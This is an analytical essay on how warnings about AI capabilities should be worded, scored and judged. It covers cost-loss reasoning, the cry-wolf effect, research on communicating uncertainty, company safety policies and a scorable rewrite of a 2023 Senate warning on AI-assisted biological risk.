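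Opponents of regulation use failed predictions, though often from other fields. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS called AI "the latest in a series of panics", alongside forecasts of famine and overpopulation. He named no AI forecast that had failed. He also counted as wrong a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. But that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis suggested.

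Clark himself is the clearest example of someone changing his mind because of an old warning. In his 2024 review, he wrote that AI forecasters, including him, had a poor record of predicting when harms would arrive and how severe they would be. GPT-2 had made him doubt his timing and some of the policies based on it, and he increasingly disagreed with proposals to require licences for AI development or to halt it worldwide. He still saw a need to watch for the danger and supported government monitoring of AI capabilities, which OpenAI had also recommended in 2019.

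### A forecast of backlash from 2023

Some people who feared AI saw early that their warnings could damage their credibility. In 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, one of them argued in an online post that AI able to threaten human survival was most likely more than ten years away and that, if so, the alarm of 2023 would begin to look foolish by 2028. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would then be harder to persuade, just as the real danger approached.

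The verdict is "not yet due". The forecast depends on a condition that nobody can confirm before 2033. It included no probability for the backlash and no test for recognising one. A scorer in 2028 could check whether public concern had fallen back to its 2022 level, or whether governments had withdrawn precautions because earlier warnings had failed.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that past AI warnings have not made later ones less believed. Concern stayed high through 2025, and finance ministries and central banks acted on a new warning within days in 2026. Readers had replied in 2023 that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the early warners had cried wolf. That prediction looks closer to what has happened. But another reader expected people to enjoy AI's benefits, see no large-scale harm, and conclude that the critics had tried to slow down something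 wonderful. Marcus's reminder that the world had not ended and Sacks's talk of a panic show that this could still happen.

### The cost of dismissing a true warning

Newport's rule of waiting for independent checks does little harm if the checks take days, but a lot if they take months. The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026, about five months after the Mythos announcement. A company that dismissed the announcement as another GPT-2 would have lost some or all of that time to prepare. The delay may have mattered less than the April headlines implied, because the NCSC says ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of those attacks.

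Companies could also act without deciding whether Mythos was exceptional. Buch told banks that the threat was a long-term shift rather than a risk "tied to any single tool", and that AI was making existing risks faster and larger rather than creating entirely new ones. She asked them to install patches sooner, replace unsupported systems and check their suppliers. If Marcus and Newport were right that cheaper models could already do much of the same work, these steps were more urgent, because attackers could get those models immediately.

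## How many false alarms should a careful warner expect to give?

If a danger would do great harm and protecting against it takes little effort, a careful warner should expect most warnings to be false alarms. A company that patches its software early because of a false warning loses some staff time, but one that ignores a true warning may lose its whole network. So it can make sense to issue a warning, and to act on it, even when the event probably won't happen.

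### The cost-loss rule

In the road-salting experiment, salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was above the cost-loss ratio. The same rule holds for any protection that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. People who protect themselves pay *C* whatever happens, while people who go unprotected lose *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio.

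*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is $60 ÷ $600, or 10%. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

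Nine in ten is the upper limit because the share of false alarms would be that high only if every estimate behind a warning were just above the 10% threshold. If the boy's estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the ones above 10% would average 55%, and 45% of his warnings would be false. When dangers are rare, low estimates are much more common than high ones. If each estimate were 2.7 times as common as one ten percentage points higher, about 80% of his warnings would be false.

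Engineers use the same reasoning. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) describes a method that issues warnings while the risk of failure is still fairly low, because a collapse usually costs far more than the disruption to traffic. The best threshold varies by region because these costs differ.

The rule uses the probability of a loss, but a capability warning gives only the probability of a capability. If there is a 40% chance that AI will become able to break into hospital networks, and a 10% chance that someone would then use it to attack a particular hospital successfully, the chance of a loss is 4%. The hospital should pay for protection if its cost-loss ratio is 2%, but not if it is 5%, even if it fully believes the warning.

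### When the warner and the listeners have different costs

In an online discussion about whether people who warn of AI risks have cried wolf, one reader imagined a shepherd with a cost-loss ratio of 1 to 100 and neighbours with a ratio of 1 to 10. If the shepherd thinks a wolf is 5% likely, he should give a warning because the chance is above his 1% threshold, but his neighbours should stay at home because it is below their 10% threshold. On average, 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false. If each response costs the neighbours one unit, responding to all 20 would cost them 20 units and save them only ten.

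The neighbours will learn to ignore the shepherd even though nobody in this example is dishonest or irrational, and they may ignore the 21st warning when there really is a wolf. The problem is that a shout of "wolf" sounds the same whether the shepherd means a 5% chance or a 60% chance. If he gave the number, his neighbours could stay at home at 5% and come running at 60%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the general result that, in the standard cost-loss model, the true probability minimises avoidable expense at every cost-loss ratio. A warning without a probability works best only for people whose ratio is close to the one the warner had in mind.

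Even a numerical probability can mislead people who don't know what it refers to. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers treat "5% chance" as a claim that there is a wolf, lose patience, and stay in bed on the day it comes. A reader of the parable pointed out that the boy might mean either that a wolf has a 5% chance of coming on any evening, or that he now sees signs that make him 5% sure one is in the village. A constant risk of 5% a day means a 51% chance of at least one wolf in two weeks, which may justify building a fence but gives no reason to run up the hill on one evening rather than another. Similarly, a general risk of AI-assisted attacks may justify better backups, while signs of a particular attack may justify disconnecting a network.

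### When listeners stop responding

Roulston and Smith then stopped assuming that everyone responds. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so a boy who warns at any estimate of 10% or higher gets help from only 10% of the villagers. The table applies this model to the village, with the boy's estimates again spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Boy warns from | Villagers who respond | False alarm ratio | Wolves that come without a warning | Average cost |
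|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 100% | $300 |
| 10% | 100% | 45% | 1% | $57 |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 1% | $276 |
| 59% | 59% | 21% | 34% | $199 |

With these impatient villagers, the best threshold is 59% rather than 10%. A third of the wolves then come without a warning, but the village still does better because more people respond when the boy shouts. When protection costs almost nothing relative to the loss, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

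Roulston and Smith chose this model because it made the algebra simple, and they had no data on how people really respond. They also tried milder forms of intolerance, including one with a cost-loss ratio of 1% in which about 40% of people respond if warnings start at a 1% probability and about 79% if they start at 30%. The best threshold is then about 30%, which cuts the average cost by about half. But raising the threshold saves less than 5% if people respond only to near-certain forecasts and such forecasts are very rare.

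Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated flood warnings in which trust rose after each correct warning and fell after each false alarm or missed flood. Low-probability warnings did harm even when protection was free, because each false alarm left people less prepared for the next flood. In one run, false alarms over about ten years made a severe flood 12 years later more damaging, despite an accurate warning. The choice of warning threshold mattered more where floods were rare and forecasters had few chances to regain trust.

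That last result is a worry for people who warn about new AI capabilities, because they also have few chances to be proved right. But Sawada and colleagues assumed how trust would change, and studies of real warnings disagree about whether the cry-wolf effect is large. So neither model can provide a threshold for AI warnings.

A higher threshold also means that people with good reason to act on a 10% chance get no warning. Roulston and Smith recommended that forecasters give only probabilities unless they are willing to state and justify their assumptions about users' costs and tolerance of false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) partly supports this. In its experiment, students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay 25 or 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Probabilities worked better for persuading students to depart from their usual best choice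 when the odds had changed, while recommendations worked better for persuading them to stick to it when it was right. Recommendations without probabilities were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, and giving both captured most of the benefits.

### How fast should listeners lose trust?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of events a 10% chance, and a sceptic thinks the true chance is 1%. Each event has a 90% chance of not happening if the forecaster is right and a 99% chance if the sceptic is right, so each non-event favours the sceptic by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who began undecided would need to see 25 non-events in a row before favouring the sceptic by 10 to 1. A single event would favour the forecaster by 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10 to 1, which would cancel out about 24 non-events.

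The table repeats the calculation for other stated probabilities, always against a sceptic who says 1%.

| Stated probability | Odds for the sceptic after one non-event | Non-events in a row for odds of 10 to 1 | Chance of five non-events in a row if the forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 to 1 | 227 | 90% |
| 5% | 1.04 to 1 | 56 | 77% |
| 10% | 1.10 to 1 | 25 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.98 to 1 | 4 | 3% |
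| 80% | 4.95 to 1 | 2 | 0.03% |

A forecaster who said 80% gets almost no protection from this argument. Compared with a sceptic who said 1%, two failures are enough to bring the odds to 10 to 1 against the forecaster. That sceptic is an extreme comparison, but a milder one doesn't help the forecaster much. If the sceptic said 50%, each failure counts 2.5 to 1 against the forecaster, and three in a row count about 16 to 1.

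The cost-loss rule doesn't justify the 80% forecast either. By that rule, people may have been right to take precautions, but if their cost-loss ratio was 5%, they would have been right to take the same precautions at a 10% chance. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% should have said so, because there was no need to exaggerate to persuade them.

These calculations assume that the events are independent. Five warnings based on the same trend may all fail for the same reason, in which case they should count for little more than one failure.

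### Warnings about a rising risk

Some risks grow over time, so early false alarms are weak evidence against later warnings. Scott Alexander made this argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), using the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thought some opponents of California's SB 1047 were reasoning like the patient when they dismissed concerns about larger AI models because smaller ones had turned out to be safe.

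A numerical example supports the argument. Suppose the chance that a dangerous capability appears is 1% for the next generation of models and doubles with each generation until the capability appears. A forecaster states the correct probability for each generation.

| Model generation | Stated chance | Chance that every warning so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 99% |
| Second | 2% | 97% |
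| Third | 4% | 93% |
| Fourth | 8% | 86% |
| Fifth | 16% | 72% |
| Sixth | 32% | 49% |

There is a 72% chance that the first five warnings are all false alarms, even though the forecaster has made no mistakes. The sixth warning is about a risk of nearly one in three. Someone who judged the forecaster only by those five warnings would be least willing to listen when the danger became serious.

The five failures should still reduce trust somewhat. A listener who at first gave a 50% chance each to the forecaster being right and to a skeptic who said the capability would never arrive should now give the forecaster 42%. But the listener's estimate of the risk should rise from 0.5% for the first generation to about 13% for the sixth, which is 42% of 32%. The listener therefore has much more reason to take precautions, despite trusting the forecaster less.

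This argument depends on the risk really rising, which the failed warnings can't establish. Five non-events fit a constant 1% risk slightly better than one that doubles. Evidence of a rising risk has to come from elsewhere, such as tests in which each new model completes more of a simulated attack. Alexander accepted this limit and contrasted the doctor with "Penny Panic", who predicts before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so her repeated failures should count against her. People should lose trust in her quickly if she says 98% each time, and slowly if she says 2%.

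### Can this excuse any number of failures?

Some of Alexander's readers objected that he had assumed AI must become dangerous at some point, which sceptics dispute. One reasonably asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. Alexander argued that people who warn only that the event might happen this time aren't proved wrong when it doesn't, but if they never say more than "might", they can't be proved right either.

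Stating probabilities limits how many false alarms a forecaster can excuse. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 30 independent events should expect about three of them to happen, and there is only a 4% chance that none will. The limit is firmer for a forecaster whose probabilities keep doubling, because a probability that has risen from 32% to 64% can't double again without exceeding 100%. If the capability hasn't appeared by the time the next doubling is due, the forecaster must admit that the risk was not doubling.

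Scorers also need to count every forecast, including those about events that never happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an "extremist" who always forecast far too high. The extremist's average squared error across all cases was about ten times that of an ideal forecaster, but among the highest 5% of outcomes it was about a quarter lower than the ideal forecaster's. People who look back at forecasts only after a disaster may therefore reward whoever always predicted one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, since nobody checks their forecasts if the disaster doesn't happen.

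Even complete records may be too short to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and others who made random errors. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests. Only eight of the AI warnings scored in earlier sections count towards a false alarm ratio, and they come from several forecasters.

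The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which calls such figures speculation disguised by "pseudo-quantification". If nobody can tell whether a risk is 5% or 0.5%, someone with a cost-loss ratio of 1% can't use the rule to decide whether to act. This is a serious problem for estimates of human extinction, which can happen only once and leaves no record to check, but it is less of a problem for dated capability warnings, because a forecaster can make dozens and find out within a few years how many came true.

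## How should a warning be worded so that it stays credible?

People who state uncertainty as a number or a range usually keep their audience's trust at first, and seem to lose less of it if the claim turns out to be wrong. The case for other sensible practices, such as naming in advance who will judge the claim, rests mostly on reasoning and on how earlier AI warnings went wrong, because hardly anyone has tested these practices on the public.

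### What does admitting uncertainty do to trust?

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They rated their trust from 1 to 7:

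| | Figure only | With a range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change either rating, but the vague sentence lowered both. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The fifth experiment used a real story on the BBC News website, where adding a range to the unemployment rate did not reduce readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians.

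These were facts about the past and present, not forecasts. The sentence also gave less information than the range, so it may have done badly because it was vague rather than because it was in words. A later study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries had similar results for COVID statistics, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*. The study's paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that vague wording damaged trust in the source in only one of two studies, but still advises against replacing a known range with a general remark about uncertainty.

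*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used fictitious situations.

Stating uncertainty helps preserve trust when a claim turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID vaccine. One group read that it was 60% effective. The other read that it was 50% to 70% effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. The two groups trusted the official equally at first. Both then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, and trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation more in the group given the single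 figure than in the group given the range.

The new figure was outside the range too, so the cautious official was also wrong but kept more trust. However, the announcements differed in other ways, as the confident official promised that the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one only hoped it would. Dries, McDowell and colleagues also concluded in *When evidence changes* that communicating uncertainty protects trust, based on an experiment in which 800 people read about a vaccine's possible side effects.

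A forecaster who issues AI warnings for years will have to admit uncertainty many times. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) wrote that they knew of no research on whether repeatedly admitting uncertainty affects trust.

### Ten practices

The table rates the support for each practice as a way to keep a warning credible.

| Practice | Support | Basis |
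|---|---|---|
| Separate capability from use and harm | Reasoning only | People judge a capability warning by whether an attack followed |
| Give a number or range | Good | Many experiments, though mostly about facts |
| Choose phrases that point towards the event | Weak | A few experiments by one team, with mixed results |
| Give a spread of dates | Reasoning only | Newspapers treated *AI 2027*'s most likely year as a firm forecast |
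| State conditions | Reasoning only | Unclear conditions make AI warnings hard to score |
| Write resolution criteria and name a judge | Good for scoring, untested for trust | Raters often cannot settle loosely worded forecasts |
| Name early signs | Reasoning only | Forecasters can correct themselves before the deadline |
| Present precaution as precaution | Weak | One study found marginally higher trust |
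| Let outsiders test the claim | Moderate | Outside tests supported Anthropic's main claim about Mythos Preview |
| Publish grades and corrections | Weak | People forgive errors more readily if they learn the reasons |

### Wording the claim

A warning should address capability, use and harm in separate sentences, each with its own probability if possible. The sentence about capability should also contain the date, because reporters and politicians shorten warnings. Amodei himself left the condition in his 2023 written testimony out of his spoken statement. Forecasters can limit what is lost by writing the short version themselves.

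A warning that gives a probability range should explain what the range represents, since "20% to 40%" could describe the spread of a panel's forecasts or one person's doubts about the evidence. It should also give a central figure, because the Brier formula used for scoring takes a single probability. A panel should probably publish the spread of its forecasts rather than say that experts disagree. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found that reports of scientific disagreement never had positive effects, whereas error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none.

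Some honest labels reduce a warning's force. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people trusted and used information less when a label described the evidence as low or uncertain in quality, and giving a reason for the label made no difference. An agency that marks a judgement "low confidence" should expect the same effect, but omitting the label would mislead people who need to know how weak the evidence is.

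Wording that points towards the event, such as "a 10% chance that AI will do this", has only a limited advantage over "unlikely" when the probability is low. When the probability is high, giving the number alone is safer.

A warning can give a probability for each of several dates, such as "10% by the end of 2027, 35% by 2029 and 60% by 2032". A scorer can then grade each date separately, and a reader can see that the forecaster thinks 2027 is unlikely. But a headline has room for only one year, so the forecaster should say which one to quote.

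In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC gave a conditional warning. "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations", it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It did not say how likely defences were to lag, so readers can't work out the overall chance. Suppose a forecaster thinks a lag is 60% likely, and puts the chance of greater vulnerability at 45% with a lag and 10% without one. The overall chance is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10%, or 31%. Publishing all these figures lets a scorer grade the forecast whether or not defences lag.

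### Making the claim checkable

Resolution criteria should name the test and its version, the threshold, and who will judge the result. They should also state what happens if nobody runs the test, which is common in biology. The judge should have no stake in the answer. Several of the forecasts about automated research lacked such a judge, so outsiders have little reason to trust the grades, even fair ones.

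A warning that names early signs lets readers update before the deadline, but the estimates before and after each sign have to be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 30% chance by 2028 and says that this would rise to 50% if an open-weight model passed a certain test next year. If the model has a 40% chance of passing, the estimate must fall to about 17% if it fails, because 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 17% is about 30%. The warning should include both figures so that readers also know what would lower the estimate.

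When a company adopts safeguards as a precaution, it should say whether it has shown the capability, has ruled it out, or can do neither. Otherwise, people may later count the decision as a false alarm. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a Canadian study in which people read about conflicting evidence on a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

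Outside testing matters most for warnings from companies that could profit from them. A useful test includes running the model with its safeguards off, and the tester must be free to publish a disappointing result. Where security rules out such a test, the company can at least publish its claim in a formal document. Ryan Greenblatt, who graded Amodei's forecast about code for Redwood Research, wrote that he believed specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards but put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements.

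A forecaster should publish grades for successes and failures alike, on the promised date and next to the original wording. The AI Futures Project does much of this. It graded *AI 2027*, published a post correcting misunderstandings about its timelines, and invited readers to forecast benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for 2026. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei would not admit errors than that Amodei's forecasts were too bold.

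### Will anyone act on a hedged warning?

Some campaigners object that careful wording wastes a warning. One argued in an online discussion that it is very hard to get urgent political action if every message stresses uncertainty, and that politicians are used to plainer language. In his view, short public statements can be confident because anyone who wants the details can find them elsewhere. He also thought overconfidence loses credibility mainly with technical people, and that the public and officials are the ones who matter now. If the danger is as great as he believes, getting action is worth losing some credibility.

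*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings. Among posts by the same user, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain were shared about 4% less. In an experiment with 292 people, participants were also less willing to share uncertain versions of ten posts and trusted them less. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that numerical uncertainty slightly weakened attitudes but did not reduce credibility. Confident advisers are also more persuasive than less confident ones when listeners never learn whether the advice was right.

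Campaigners may also see the harm from hedging more clearly than its benefits. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. A hedge about AI risk would therefore reduce trust most among a campaign's own supporters.

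But the Twitter experiment tested stacked hedges rather than probabilities. One confident post said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works, and the uncertain version said the study "suggests" that it "might potentially" work. The result is a good reason to avoid "might potentially", but it is little evidence about the effect of "a 30% chance".

Making a warning more urgent doesn't reliably lead to action. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults. Some read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern or support for policies such as retraining. The warnings raised concern overall, but not support for those policies. Only the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because the date seemed more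 believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Exaggerating how soon a danger will arrive therefore raises the risk of a false alarm and may gain nothing in return.

Blunt messages about extinction have also done poorly in tests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs and children did best, followed by those about weapons of mass destruction, and those about existential risk did worst. The authors work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction messages look weak. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people would act on any of them.

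The most favourable result for blunt warnings comes from a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, 89 attendees gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and there was no comparison group that heard a hedged version. AI experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reading articles on AI safety produced only a minor trend towards more concern, which could have been due to chance.

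A concrete example seems to work better than a confident tone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and participants no longer dismissed future risks as implausible. The script had changed in other ways too, and focus groups are small, so the result is only suggestive. Still, describing what a model has already done before giving the probability of what comes next may make a warning more forceful without overstating the forecast.

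A number can also be alarming if people have something to compare it with. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Few people would take that as a reassuring hedge. The example works because passengers can compare the risk with that of other flights and know what they would do.

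The best answer to the campaigners is to give a probability for the event and a definite recommendation for action. "There is a 20% chance of this by the end of 2027, and that is high enough for every hospital to test its backups this month" is honest about the odds and still urgent. The road-salting experiments support giving advice and a probability together, and suggest that a small probability alone can lead people to do nothing. This approach gets less attention, so a campaigner who needs a headline tomorrow may do better with a flat prediction, provided that no one whose trust matters remembers it when the date passes.

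### Does grading discourage forecasts?

Greenblatt worried that his post on Amodei's missed prediction would discourage company leaders from making specific ones. The worry is reasonable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 70% confidence has a 97% chance of missing at least one. If critics treat any miss as a disgrace, the safest course for leaders is to say only that AI "could" be dangerous.

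His remedy was to praise company leaders who make checkable short-term predictions and admit when they are wrong. He asked Anthropic for forecasts for the next three to 12 months, such as which software tasks AI would be able to do alone. Short deadlines help because a forecaster builds up a record sooner, and one error then matters less. Graders can also publish the whole record, including every miss, and list the companies that made no checkable forecast, so that staying silent also counts against a company.

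### Weather alerts and company commitments

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado watch when conditions favour tornadoes, usually over a large area for several hours, and asks people to review their plans. It issues a warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one, usually for a small area and less than an hour, and tells people to take shelter. Forecasters can therefore alert people early without telling them to take shelter, although many people confuse the two terms.

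In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to measured capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each policy is in effect a promise that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will add certain protections before releasing it. The policy also works as a warning, because outsiders can see from it which capabilities worry the developer. A company that delays a product or pays for extra security gives stronger evidence of its concern than one that only issues a statement.

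| | Tornado watch and warning | Company commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Favourable conditions, then a tornado seen or on radar | A test result, or a failure to rule the capability out |
| Who decides | A public agency | The company that sells the model |
| Who must act | The public | The company |
| When it ends | Within hours | Usually no fixed date |

Commitments are weakest where the company has discretion. It chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests, and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policies also have no dates, so a hospital can't use them to decide when to prepare. When companies apply a level as a precaution, outsiders can't tell from the label whether the danger is proven.

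Borrowing "watch" and "warning" from weather forecasting would fix that last problem. An AI watch could mean that a capability may arrive within a stated period, and a warning that a named model has shown it in a test. The December 2026 results on the simulated network Zero Energy would justify a warning, while the forecast that open-weight models will match them during 2027 would be a watch. Each should come with its own instructions for companies and the public.

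The level on an AI warning scale would be hard to lower, because a published model stays available long after a storm would have passed. The colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced in 2002 never fell below yellow, the middle of its five levels, and the government replaced it in 2011 with alerts that carry an end date. AI warnings could expire too, so that an agency would have to renew each one and explain why it still applies. An agency could also lower the level once most organisations had installed a defence, even if the capability remained.

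### Rewriting the 2023 Senate warning

Amodei told the Senate there was a "substantial risk" that, within two to three years, AI would fill in "all the missing pieces" for a biological attack unless appropriate safeguards were in place. A scorable version might read as follows, with invented probabilities because he gave none.

> We see a 30% chance that by 25 July 2026 leading AI models, with their safeguards off, will enable at least half of a group of laboratory beginners to complete harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus. At least twice as many must succeed as with the internet alone. We put the chance at 10% by July 2025 and 60% by July 2028. An independent panel will judge the forecast for each date from a randomised trial of at least 100 people, using models available on that date. If nobody publishes such a trial within a year of the date, the forecast for that date is void.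 We will raise our estimates if models outscore virologists at solving laboratory problems, and lower them if beginners do no better with AI than without it. We are not forecasting an attack. These odds are high enough that developers should build safeguards now and Congress should pay for the trials.

| Change | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial risk" becomes 30% | A scorer can grade it | It sounds as though the event probably won't happen |
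| "Two to three years" becomes three dates | One miss doesn't discredit the whole forecast | No single year for a headline |
| "All the missing pieces" becomes success by half of beginners | It tests ability as well as knowledge | A dangerous 30% success rate would count as a false alarm |
| "Unless" there are safeguards becomes "with their safeguards off" | New safeguards can't excuse a failed forecast | The case for safeguards needs its own sentence |
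| A panel and a trial decide | The company doesn't grade itself | Trials cost money, and without one there is no verdict |
| It names signs that would change the estimate | Readers can follow progress before the deadline | More detail for an audience to forget |
| It makes no forecast of an attack | A quiet year can't refute it | The most frightening part of the message |

The threshold is as high as one half because a trial of ordinary size can determine whether half of beginners succeed, while a modest effect would be hard to detect. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial by Active Site, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

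That 2025 trial would have settled the forecast for the first date. Far fewer than half of the beginners with AI succeeded, so the 10% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.01. The 2026 forecast would still be unresolved, and a trial to settle it would have to be published by July 2027. Both early signs appeared in 2025 and pointed in opposite directions, so a reader would have learned that knowledge had arrived before practical ability, which the original wording could not show.

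The full warning is too long for a senator to repeat to a reporter, so the witness also needs a one-sentence version for the hearing: "There is about a three-in-ten chance that within three years AI will be able to guide a beginner through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, and we should build safeguards now." This keeps the probability, the deadline and the action, while the judge, the threshold and the other dates can stay in the written testimony.
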